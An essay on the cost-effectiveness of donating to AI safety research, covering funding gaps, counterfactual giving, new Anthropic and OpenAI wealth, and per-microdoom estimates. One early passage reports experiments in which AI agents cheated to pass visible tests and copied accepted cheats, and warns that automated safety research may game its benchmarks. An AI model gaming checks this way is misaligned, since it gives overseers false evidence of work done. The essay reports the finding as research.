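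Gan's regulator reallocates a large share of a leading company's computing power, which a donor can't buy. Gan cites Anthropic's figure that safety took up about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. Increasing that share is mainly up to companies, regulators and the advocates who lobby them. Donors can make more use of Gan's result that early knowledge is more valuable, which favours giving now. But Gan's main scenario assumes that knowledge stays just as useful as AI becomes stronger, and the trouble with monitoring written reasoning suggests that some of it will become less useful.

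### When AI does the safety research

AI systems have started to do this research themselves. Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes a system from Anthropic that searches the literature, proposes a training method, tests it and keeps whatever works. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the system had improved scores for all ten types of misbehaviour it worked on, without making the models less capable in general. Each type had its own benchmark, so the results don't show that the models would behave better elsewhere. An automated system that keeps whatever raises a score could easily repeat the mistake of training models only to do well on the test.

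AI agents could make a donation more valuable, because a nonprofit that can't find enough good researchers could spend the money on agents instead. But companies can use the same agents, often with better models and far more computing power. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a project from $100,000 to $20,000, so that a $100,000 gift pays for five projects instead of one. If companies would have done 90% of that work anyway, the gift adds only half a project. At the old cost, it would have added a whole project if nobody else would have done it.

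Donated money is more likely to gain value where someone has to check what AI agents produce. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

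A team of AI agents working on alignment could therefore fill its shared records with methods that pass the tests but fail in real use. Companies will want to catch this, but they also want to release their next model. As companies automate their safety research, a nonprofit could become more valuable if it has private tests and people who can tell real improvements from fake ones, and less valuable if it mostly runs routine experiments.

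## Whether one more donation changes what gets done

Even if research can lower the risk, a particular gift may add nothing to the research. A richer funder might have paid for the same work, or the nonprofit might already have money but lack people to hire.

### How another funder can cancel a gift

Suppose a nonprofit needs $500,000 for next year's experiments, and a foundation intends to cover whatever other donors don't. If a donor gives $10,000, the foundation pays $490,000 and the same experiments go ahead. In effect she has given $10,000 to the foundation, so the good she does depends on how it uses the money it saves.

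Let p be the chance that the foundation would have paid. Let k be the good that the freed money does elsewhere, as a share of the good it would have done at the nonprofit. The gift then keeps this share of its face value:

(1 − p) + p × k

If there is a 70% chance that the foundation would have paid anyway, and the money it saves does half as much good elsewhere, the gift keeps 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of its value. The table shows some other cases.

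| Chance that the foundation would have paid | Freed money does no good | Freed money does half as much good | Freed money does as much good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 53% | 100% |

A gift is close to worthless only if the foundation was almost certain to pay for the work anyway and then wastes the money it saves. If the gift keeps 65% of its value, research has to avert a microdoom for about $27 million instead of $41 million to match a benchmark charity. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much risk the research removes.

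### Why good groups still have funding gaps

Foundations leave many funding gaps open, even at groups they admire. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote that the field mainly lacks people who can find and assess projects. A commenter who sometimes assesses grants for another funder was puzzled that, if money was plentiful, he could still name five groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million well.

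The staff member gave several reasons, and each has a different effect on a small gift.

| Why the gap remains | What a small gift does |
|---|---|
| The group wants more of its money from other funders | Adds its full value, and may let the group accept more from Coefficient Giving |
| The group could use the money, but less well than Coefficient Giving's other grantees | Adds its full value, but does less good than Coefficient Giving's last grant |
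| The group's needs have grown since its last grant, and nobody has had time to look again | Pays for extra work now, but may shrink the next grant |
| The group is waiting for a decision | Brings the work forward by some months |

Sometimes a group has no funding gap because it has just won a large grant, but the news hasn't spread. A donor can check by asking the group when its main funder last reviewed its budget and what the funder decided.

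The shortage of grantmakers lowers both p and k. A foundation with no time to look at a group is less likely to fill the group's funding gap, which lowers p and raises the value of the gift. But according to the same post, when nobody has time to assess where money should go, it usually sits in an account for another year, which lowers k and the value of the gift. If p falls from 70% to 40% and k from 0.5 to 0.3, the gift keeps 72% of its value instead of 65%.

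### When the nonprofit lacks people

Coefficient Giving says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most activities that would help have no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Its examples include advocacy in neglected countries and software to protect AI models from theft. A donor can't fill such a gap by giving $10,000 to an existing group that does something else.

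If a good group already has enough money in the bank for two years, a gift today pays for work in 2029, by which time much richer donors may have arrived. The shortage of people rarely makes a gift useless, though, because money can attract people. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries and buy more computing power. So it helps to ask how many months of reserves a group has, and what it decided not to do last year because it couldn't afford it.

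### Who pays for the work now

A forum digest from mid-2026, *AI safety funder bulletin*, lists the main philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. These are the five largest funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
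| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

With smaller funders included, the total is about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three quarters to a little over half. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, so one couple still funds about half the field.

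Coefficient Giving's own figures show its funding growing quickly. Its technical safety team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a wider total that also includes security and the training of new researchers rises from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

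Some of these grants are far larger than anything a small donor can give. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and a new alignment group called Resolution received $160 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a research nonprofit that raised money from several large funders in one year. Established foundations are also joining in. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

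The number of people who assess grants has grown more slowly. Late in 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators, or one for roughly every $47 million it gave that year. The team says a shortage of staff time is still the main thing stopping it from doing more.

The bulletin leaves out companies and governments, which also pay for safety research. Their spending is hard to add to the total, because work that makes a model safer often also makes it easier to sell. The figure Gan cites for Anthropic, 6% of research computing, gives some idea of one company's effort.

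### The new money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a stake worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. The company has also promised 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, held $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

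Very little of this is both certain and reserved for AI safety.

| Source | Amount | How firm it is | Reserved for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | A public promise without legal force | No |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | Announced, with no timetable | No |
| Anthropic's match for staff gifts in August 2026 | $2 billion | Already handed over | No, staff choose the charity |
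| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion of its $167 billion | Promised, with no time frame | Only a part |

Anthropic will own the Public Benefit Fund through a limited liability company. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic has not explained who will control the fund's giving but says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying. In The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, Anthropic's examples are large gifts to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, perhaps those who lose work to AI. Such giving could do a lot of good without paying for any research on catastrophic risk.

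Gifts from Anthropic staff are the most certain part of this funding. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports, citing Anthropic's filing, that the company spent $2 billion to match shares that employees gave to charity in August. Anthropic matches newer staff one for one and early staff three for one, so the employees' own gifts came to between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion. The money can still stay in donor-advised funds for years before it reaches a charity that does research.

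Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, but the restrictions end in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that employees and some other holders can sell up to 1.6 billion shares, about 9% of the company, within 76 days of the prospectus. Some new donors could therefore start giving by February.

The OpenAI Foundation gave only $41 million in 2025, about 0.025% of its assets. It has since sped up, approving $1 billion of grants in eight months and paying out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Much of this goes to causes other than AI risk, including $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for community groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

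The OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the OpenAI Foundation's programme on "AI resilience". His *Resilience in the age of AI* describes more than $130 million of grants in preparation for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. An equal split among the four areas would give model safety about $32 million, so the bulletin's $250 million looks too high for a donor interested only in how AI systems behave. The foundation's larger promise of $25 billion covers both resilience and curing diseases, and WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that it came without a time frame.

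### Giving before the money arrives

Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, gives a reason to donate sooner in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He imagines that other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he gives $200,000 now instead of splitting it evenly between the two years, the extra $100,000 raises this year's budget by 9%, compared with 1% if he gave it next year. If a 1% increase always does the same amount of good, giving the extra money now is about nine times as useful. Kaufman's main reason is that charities find it hard to grow tenfold in a year, so early money that prepares them for growth is especially valuable.

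Kaufman's example assumes a very steep rise in funding. Vasco Grilo replied that if all funding connected to effective altruism rose tenfold, it would go from about $900 million to $9 billion a year. He also expected that large funders who saw this coming would spend earlier, until a dollar did about as much good in the earlier year as in the later one. Coefficient Giving has since done this, expanding partly because it foresees a wave of new donors and thinks money groups receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. That supports Kaufman's reasoning, but a much richer funder has already acted on it.

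The advantage of giving early is therefore smaller at the end of 2026. Suppose Anthropic's founders give 1% of their pledges to AI safety each year. That would add $1.1 billion a year to a field that now receives about $1.8 billion. If each 1% increase in funding does the same amount of good, a dollar today does about 1.6 times as much good as a dollar given after the money arrives. For a dollar today to do ten times as much, the field's funding would have to rise to $18 billion a year, which would take about a seventh of the founders' pledges every year.

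Even the factor of 1.6 applies only if the nonprofit uses the money before the new donors arrive, so it is a good reason to pay for a hire in January but not to add to a large reserve.

### What happened when FTX collapsed

Donors have counted on money they expected to arrive before. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's main backers, and his Future Fund promised large grants to its charities. FTX collapsed in 2022, and Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud. Nonprofits lost grants they had planned around, and some had to return money. People had already left their jobs to start AI safety projects, so more applicants competed for roughly as much money as before.

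Anyone who rushed to give before the FTX money arrived would have done more good by waiting until it was gone. The same is true of anyone who stopped giving to AI safety because they expected FTX to pay for it, since both treated promised money as if it had already been paid.

The same mistake is less likely with Anthropic, whose value depends on a real product that earns revenue. Kaufman argues in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that nobody would claw back gifts from shares that employees had earned honestly, even if the whole industry crashed. Even a 90% fall in the share price would leave the founders' pledges worth $11 billion. Donors can also be too cautious. In December 2025 Michael Dickens, recalling FTX, gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would never go public. Anthropic went public within a year, at five times the valuation that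 Kaufman had mentioned.

But rich people often keep their money. One reader of Kaufman's post pointed out that few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

The new funders would also lose money together if the share prices of AI companies fell. The founders, the staff, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation all depend on those prices, and Tuna and Moskovitz have moved an early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. A donor whose income doesn't depend on AI could be unusually useful after a crash.

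Suppose a dollar given later does 0.6 times as much good as a dollar given today if the new money arrives, and twice as much if a crash halves the field's funding. Waiting is then better if the chance of a crash is above about 29%. This calculation leaves out most of the harm of waiting, which is that research that starts late may finish too late to matter. A donor who expects dangerous AI soon should therefore wait only if she thinks the chance of a crash is much higher than 29%.

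### Funding what large donors leave out

A donor can also avoid funding work that others would have paid for anyway by giving to groups that the largest funders can't or won't support. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claims that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant for AI safety.

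Good Ventures does not want to fund some of these groups, such as certain conservative organisations that work on AI policy. Others need money from several sources. A European policy group is more persuasive in Brussels if Europeans fund it, and many groups want Good Ventures to provide less than half of their income.

This can turn a gift into a kind of match. Suppose a group accepts no more from Good Ventures than it raises elsewhere, and does twice as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. A $10,000 gift lets it accept another $10,000 from Good Ventures. The $20,000 does as much good as $40,000 of marginal grants, but Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its $10,000 on such grants, so the gift adds the equivalent of $30,000. That is a factor of three, which is in the middle of the range Coefficient Giving claims.

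The claim still deserves some caution. Coefficient Giving made it in an appeal to donors who give at least $250,000 a year and who get personal advice that someone with $10,000 to give does not. The claim also rests on staff judgements about which projects are best. It compares the opportunity with another AI grant, so it doesn't show that the opportunity is a better use of money than malaria nets.

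The figure also dates from October 2025, when Coefficient Giving argued that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety. If climate funding has stayed the same, the ratio is now between 5 and 8. As more large donors arrive, groups will find it easier to raise the other half of their budgets, so the match will matter less.

Particular gaps can close even faster. In January 2025 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours listed several in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*. They included political campaigns, more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that avoid American money, and technical nonprofits such as FAR.AI, which he thought the main funder was probably underfunding. FAR.AI secured its $30 million by the end of that year. Foundations still can't pay for political campaigns, so gaps caused by legal limits are likely to last longer than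 those caused by a lack of staff.

A donor can do more good by funding an excellent project that someone else might have funded than a mediocre one that nobody else would. Suppose a project does three times as much good per dollar as Coefficient Giving's marginal grant, and there is a 70% chance that Coefficient Giving would have paid for it. The donor's dollar is then worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 marginal dollars. A dollar given to a project that nobody else would fund, but that does only as much good as the marginal grant, is worth 1.

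### Whether money from AI companies biases the research

Many of the new donors will own shares in a company whose risks the research covers. Anthropic's safety policy requires that its outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. But Transformer reports that Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's latest version, wrote that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Even a reviewer that owns no shares would know that a harsh report could upset its donors.

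The bias could also affect which topics get funded. Donors who believe that Anthropic does more good than harm will tend to support research that companies can use, and Karnofsky has argued for helping companies reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. According to Transformer, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to receive much of the money. The field could therefore neglect the possibility that companies should stop, even if each study is honest.

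Critics already make this complaint about existing funders. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally, but a rise in Anthropic's value may still give them more to spend on their causes. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so even the press coverage of this conflict of interest isn't fully independent.

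Some evidence points the other way. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and Coefficient Giving recommended a large grant to Redwood. This shows that funders with ties to the industry will support scrutiny of an AI company, although the company in this case was OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Most of the new money hasn't been given out yet, so the predictions about bias remain largely untested. A donor who takes those predictions seriously can favour groups that publish criticism of the companies or campaign to slow them down, and can ask any group how much of its income comes from people who own AI shares.

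### Where a small gift has an advantage

A small gift can be useful for projects too small for a large funder to assess. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $130,000 per working day. At that rate, a $10,000 request would get less than 40 minutes of the grantmaker's time. A donor who knows a capable student who needs $10,000 of computing time can spend a weekend on the decision, and she may know things about the student that wouldn't appear in an application.

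Few donors know such a person, but they can rely on someone who does. The bulletin describes Manifund, a public platform where independent people choose grants and can pay them out in days. It also describes the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects but may be slow at the moment because it is reorganising.

Independent funders can also correct a large funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to see that advances in AI had made technical safety work more valuable. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some of that work. A thousand small donors who all follow the same adviser add money but don't provide this benefit, because the adviser is in effect deciding for all of them.

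### New money for health charities

A donor who decides that AI safety will soon have plenty of money can't avoid the problem by giving to a benchmark charity instead, because those charities expect new money too. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations is part of the same expansion, and GiveDirectly is stocking up on mobile phones so that it can pay many more poor households. The same is true of animal charities, which are also preparing for new donors.

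The donor should therefore discount both gifts. GiveWell's cost per life already allows for other malaria funders moving their money, but a rich newcomer could also fill the gaps that GiveWell would otherwise ask her to fill. If a gift to AI research keeps 65% of its value and a gift to nets keeps 80%, research has to avert a microdoom for at most about $33 million. If only the AI gift loses value, the limit is stricter, at $27 million.

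New money will probably lower the value of a health gift less than the value of a gift to AI research. GiveWell's funding bar is now 6 times its benchmark, and cash for poor households, which scores 3 to 4 times the benchmark, could absorb enormous sums. So even if new donors funded everything better than cash, the last dollar would still do at least half as much good as it does now. AI research has no such floor, and if funding grows faster than the supply of capable people, the last dollar could pay for work that achieves nothing or makes AI more dangerous.

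## What the cost-effectiveness estimates show

Several people have tried to estimate what a given sum of money does to the risk from AI. Their inputs have different names, but most of the estimates multiply four things:

risk reduction per dollar = R × S × A × C

- R is the removable risk, the part of the total probability of catastrophe that research could still prevent.
- S is the share of R that the whole field removes with all the money it spends.
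- A is what one further dollar adds, as a share of the field's whole effect.
- C is the counterfactual share, which is what remains of the gift's value after allowing for other funders.

A is easier to estimate in two parts. If the field spends B dollars altogether, and a further dollar achieves m times as much as the average dollar, then A = m/B. Funders tend to pick the best projects first, so m is usually below 1. The price of a microdoom is then

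cost per microdoom = B ÷ (1,000,000 × R × S × m × C)

With R at 3% and S at 10%, the field averts 3,000 microdooms. If it spends $15 billion, averting each one costs $5 million on average. If a further dollar does half as much as the average one and the gift keeps 65% of its value, the donor pays about $15 million per microdoom. That is below the break-even price of about $41 million for a donor who counts only people alive now. The formula already accounts for other funders through C, so lowering the $41 million for them too would count them twice.

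S has to be net of any harm the research does, so it can be negative.

### Estimates for one more researcher

A set of simple models on the Effective Altruism Forum estimates how many microdooms one more career in AI safety averts. They assume that the risk from AI is above 20%. In the first model, a field of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and each doubling of the field lowers it by about 1.2 points. The field had 350 people at the time, so one more would avert 49 microdooms. If that person works for ten years at $150,000 a year, averting each microdoom costs about $31,000. In a second model, a field of 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 points, and each person added between 350 and 10,000 lowers it by the same amount. One more career then averts 10 microdooms, at $150,000 each.

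A third model assumes that the 350 people had already lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them accounted for 90% of that reduction. The average person then averts 286 microdooms, but the median person averts only 31. If contributions are that uneven, funding a typical researcher reduces risk by about a ninth as much as the average suggests.

All these prices are hundreds or thousands of times better than break-even, but this result follows almost directly from the assumption that the field can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. Nothing in the models supports that assumption, and the models' own description calls them extremely naive.

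In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year university student choosing a career, deliberately used sceptical inputs. Hazem put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% and assumed that each doubling of all the research ever done cuts that risk by a twentieth. A graduate would have 3.6 working years before AI overtakes people and would produce as much in that time as an average researcher does in 1.7 years. The field's total is about 15,000 of these average researcher-years. Hazem assumed that 30% of the graduate's contribution would not have happened otherwise. On these inputs, the graduate's work would do as much good as giving $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities, or about $5 million a year after allowing for what AI might do to the value of health donations.

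That headline estimate depends on counting 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Hazem assumes that saving a life costs $4,000, so $13.6 million would save 3,400 lives, or about 0.04 microdooms. Paying the researcher $150,000 a year would cost $540,000 in total, so each microdoom costs about $14 million. Multiplying the listed inputs directly gives about half as many microdooms, at $29 million each. If only people alive now count, the $13.6 million falls to about $1.2 million, a little over twice what the researcher costs.

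Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. In May 2026 one of its members pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Using that figure would lower the cost to about $430,000 per microdoom. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. He now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

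On their listed inputs, the first forum model credits a new researcher with about 2,700 times as many microdooms as Hazem's calculator does. The two disagree about three things:

- Each doubling of the field removes 1.2 percentage points of risk in one and 0.0375 points in the other, a factor of 32.
- The newcomer adds 1/350 to the field in one and 1.7/15,000 in the other, a factor of 25.
- The forum model makes no deduction for work that would have happened anyway, a factor of 3.3.

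Only the second can be checked by counting people and years. Hazem was least confident about the figure of 5% per doubling, which came from a forum comment suggesting 5–10%.

### Estimates for the whole field

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had modelled the cost-effectiveness of some AI safety work in 2021, starts from the field instead of the individual. One researcher's effect is so small that he finds it hard to picture. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, published a model he had made some years earlier, with these inputs:

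- The field has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points.
- It has 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked in it for 3 to 7 years on average.

The model gives a median of $267,000 per microdoom, with a range from $18,000 to $12.5 million. The input that matters most is the amount of risk the field has removed, since its upper end is 200 times its lower end. Sempere set the upper end at 2 percentage points because he was sure the true figure was below 5. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspected that the field had removed more risk than the model assumes, with fewer people but at a higher cost per person.

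The estimate is also an average over past work, so it sets m and C in the formula to 1. It covers only the good the field has done, but Sempere thinks the field may have done harm on balance by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become.

His estimate depends heavily on which average he uses. The mean cost is $938 million per microdoom, over 3,000 times the median, because in a few simulated cases the field achieved almost nothing for its money. Averaging microdooms per dollar instead gives the equivalent of $74,000 per microdoom. A donor with a fixed sum to spend should use the second average, because she wants to know how much her money buys.

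Some older estimates start with a large budget. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* uses an estimate from the careers charity 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Over 30 years, that spending comes to $3 billion. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, a 1% reduction is 1,000 microdooms, at a cost of $3 million each. The post describes it as unclear whether the 1% meant a hundredth of the risk, as assumed here, or a whole percentage point, which would lower the cost to $300,000 per microdoom.

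*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives a much less favorable estimate. It assumes that spending $1 billion a year for a century would lower existential risk from all causes from 1% to 0.99%. That buys about 1.3 microdooms a year, at $770 million each.

A website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do estimates that work on existential risk from AI costs $137 per life saved over the next 100 years, according to a comment on *Introducing Impact List* (2026). The site counts 80 years of healthy life as one life, so if 8.2 billion people would otherwise live through that century, the estimate implies about $1.4 million per microdoom. The site's creator relied heavily on language models for the inputs and did not adjust for other funders or for the difference between the average dollar and the next one.

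| Estimate | Cost per microdoom | Input that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Forum model, equal gain per doubling | $31,000 | Risk that 100,000 people would remove |
| Forum model, straight line | $150,000 | Risk that 10,000 people would remove |
| Sempere, median | $267,000 | Risk the field has removed so far |
| *Introducing Impact List* | $1.4 million | Cost of a small change in the risk |
| *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* | $3 million | Effect of $100 million a year |
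| Hazem, before the correction | $14 million | Probability of catastrophe |
| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | $770 million | Effect of $1 billion a year |

Six of the seven estimates beat $41 million, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates rely on each other and on the same few guesses, and people who think AI risk research is cost-effective are more likely to make such estimates. Most of the estimates leave out harm. Some also describe the field when it was much smaller and an extra dollar probably did more.

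### Prices that funders would accept

Other figures in circulation look like estimates but are thresholds, meaning the most that someone thinks a funder should pay, so they don't show that anyone has bought a microdoom at that price. Among those Sempere collects, one grantmaker's gut feeling was $1 million to $10 million per microdoom, a figure from Open Philanthropy works out at $200 million, and an earlier answer of Sempere's own works out at $700 million or more. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* uses the median of one such collection, about $4.6 million, to illustrate how people arrive at astronomical results.

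Sempere thinks that confusing what something is worth with what it costs has led people to overvalue longtermist projects. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that, because excellent ones cost less than $500. In the same way, $41 million is the right figure for choosing between AI research and malaria nets. A donor who has already chosen AI research should look for the cheapest microdoom, and a group that offers one for $30 million is a poor choice if another offers one for $3 million.

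### Rethink Priorities' model

The most elaborate current attempt to estimate cost-effectiveness comes from the research group Rethink Priorities (2026), whose model compares eight funds, including Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. In May, the group launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, staff first simulate each fund's results thousands to millions of times. They then define a set of worldviews that differ on questions such as how much animals count, how much the far future counts and how bad it is to risk doing harm. Every fund gets a score under each worldview. The model allocates an imaginary $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more, and uses several methods to find a compromise between the worldviews.

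The model divides a budget and scores catastrophic-risk funds in years of life saved, so it doesn't give a price per microdoom to compare with the others. A staff member explained that the results can be sensitive to giving any weight to effects more than 500 years away, since most of the expected value of preventing extinction lies there. That is why the model uses 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight. Under a very cautious worldview, giving weight to the far future can also count against some catastrophic-risk funds, if they have a large enough chance of raising the risk of extinction.

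An earlier version of the model shows how much a donor's attitude to harm can matter. By default, it gave a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good, and a harmful effect was 30% as large as a good one. For a donor who adds up expected gains and losses, the possible harm cancels only about an eighth of the expected benefit. But for a larger project with similar inputs, nearly all the scoring rules that penalise risk gave a negative result.

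Rethink Priorities says its model's uncertain inputs include the share of extinction risk that comes from AI and how much particular work can reduce it. The model handles moral disagreement much better than a single multiplication does, but someone still has to guess R and S. The group discloses that it has received grants from Longview, whose fund it evaluates. One critic in the comments on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Marcus Davis, who runs the group, replied that the inputs are public and invited the critic to say which ones were wrong.

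### The same estimate with hopeful and sceptical inputs

The formula shows where a hopeful donor and a sceptical one disagree. Both sets of inputs below are illustrative, and I chose them so that a reasonable person could accept either.

| Input | Hopeful | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| R, removable risk | 6% | 0.5% |
| S, share the field removes | 20% | 2% |
| B, total spending | $10 billion | $40 billion |
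| m, next dollar compared with the average | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C, counterfactual share | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cost per microdoom | $2.1 million | $5 billion |

A $10,000 gift to a benchmark charity would save two lives. With optimistic inputs, the same gift to AI risk research saves 39 lives in expectation, and the research is about 20 times as cost-effective as it would be at the break-even price of $41 million. With sceptical inputs, the gift saves a sixtieth of a life in expectation, and the research is about 120 times less cost-effective than at the break-even price.

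R and S account for most of the gap between the hopeful and sceptical estimates. The hopeful donor can switch any one of her inputs to the sceptical value and still prefer research. If she switches both R and S, her price rises to $250 million and she should buy nets. A sceptic who adopts only the hopeful values of R and S gets a price of $42 million, which is almost exactly break-even. Arguments about how much money the field has or who else would pay matter less, unless the donor is already close to break-even.

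A donor who can't decide between the two columns should average the lives her gift would save under each, rather than the costs per life. If she gives the hopeful column a 5% chance and the sceptical one 95%, her gift saves about two lives in expectation, the same as the benchmark. She can rely on that figure only if she is willing to base her decision on the less likely column.

### Why the middle is more likely than the ends

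Each of the five inputs could easily be wrong by more than the table suggests. If each could be ten times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 100,000 in either direction. For an estimate of $10 million per microdoom, the true cost could then be anywhere from $100 to $1 trillion.

The price reaches either end, though, only if all five errors push it in the same direction. If each input is equally likely to be ten times too high, about right or ten times too low, and the errors are independent, there are 3⁵ = 243 equally likely combinations. Only two of them reach the ends, while 141, or 58%, leave the price within a factor of ten of the middle.

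If the errors follow a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of inputs. When each of five inputs has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of ten, the 90% range for their product extends a factor of 10^√5, or about 170, in either direction. For an estimate of $10 million, the range is $59,000 to $1.7 billion. This is far narrower than ten orders of magnitude, but the break-even price still falls well inside it.

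In Sempere's model, combining the most favourable ends of his four ranges gives about $3,000 per microdoom, and combining the least favourable ends gives $105 million, over 30,000 times as much. The range he reports spans a factor of about 700.

The errors may not be independent. Someone who finds AI alarming and the field impressive will tend to choose a high R, a high S and a high m together, which makes extreme estimates more likely. Other beliefs, such as thinking the problem is nearly hopeless, lead to a high R and a low S, whose effects on the estimate partly cancel.

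### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone publishes figures such as how much a $10 million donation to a particular group would reduce the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens, the donor who favours a halt, answered that nobody could do this with anything like GiveWell's rigour. An evaluator would have to make up highly uncertain inputs, he said, and readers would disagree about these inputs, and changing them would greatly change the result. He still thinks people should try more often, because it makes them put numbers on their beliefs.

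GiveWell can rely on trials, but no trial can show whether a grant prevented a catastrophe. As a partial substitute, Sempere suggests evaluating training programmes by comparing applicants who were barely accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. That could show whether a programme produces more or better researchers, but not how their work affects the risk.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and before that at GiveWell, pointed to how quickly the field changes. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. One study that GiveWell relies on took about eight years from start to publication. An AI estimate that took as long would be out of date by the time it was published. Zabel also thought that fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on such estimates,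 and that comparing AI groups with GiveWell's charities requires taking a position on population ethics and other disputed questions.

Austin Chen of Manifund, the public funding platform, added that few people can do this kind of analysis well, and that publishing criticism takes a thick skin in a small field where everyone knows each other. The large funders, he said, already show their analyses to their own donors, and they would gain little by publishing them and could get into trouble. These obstacles look easier to overcome than the lack of trials, since a donor could pay an independent evaluator.

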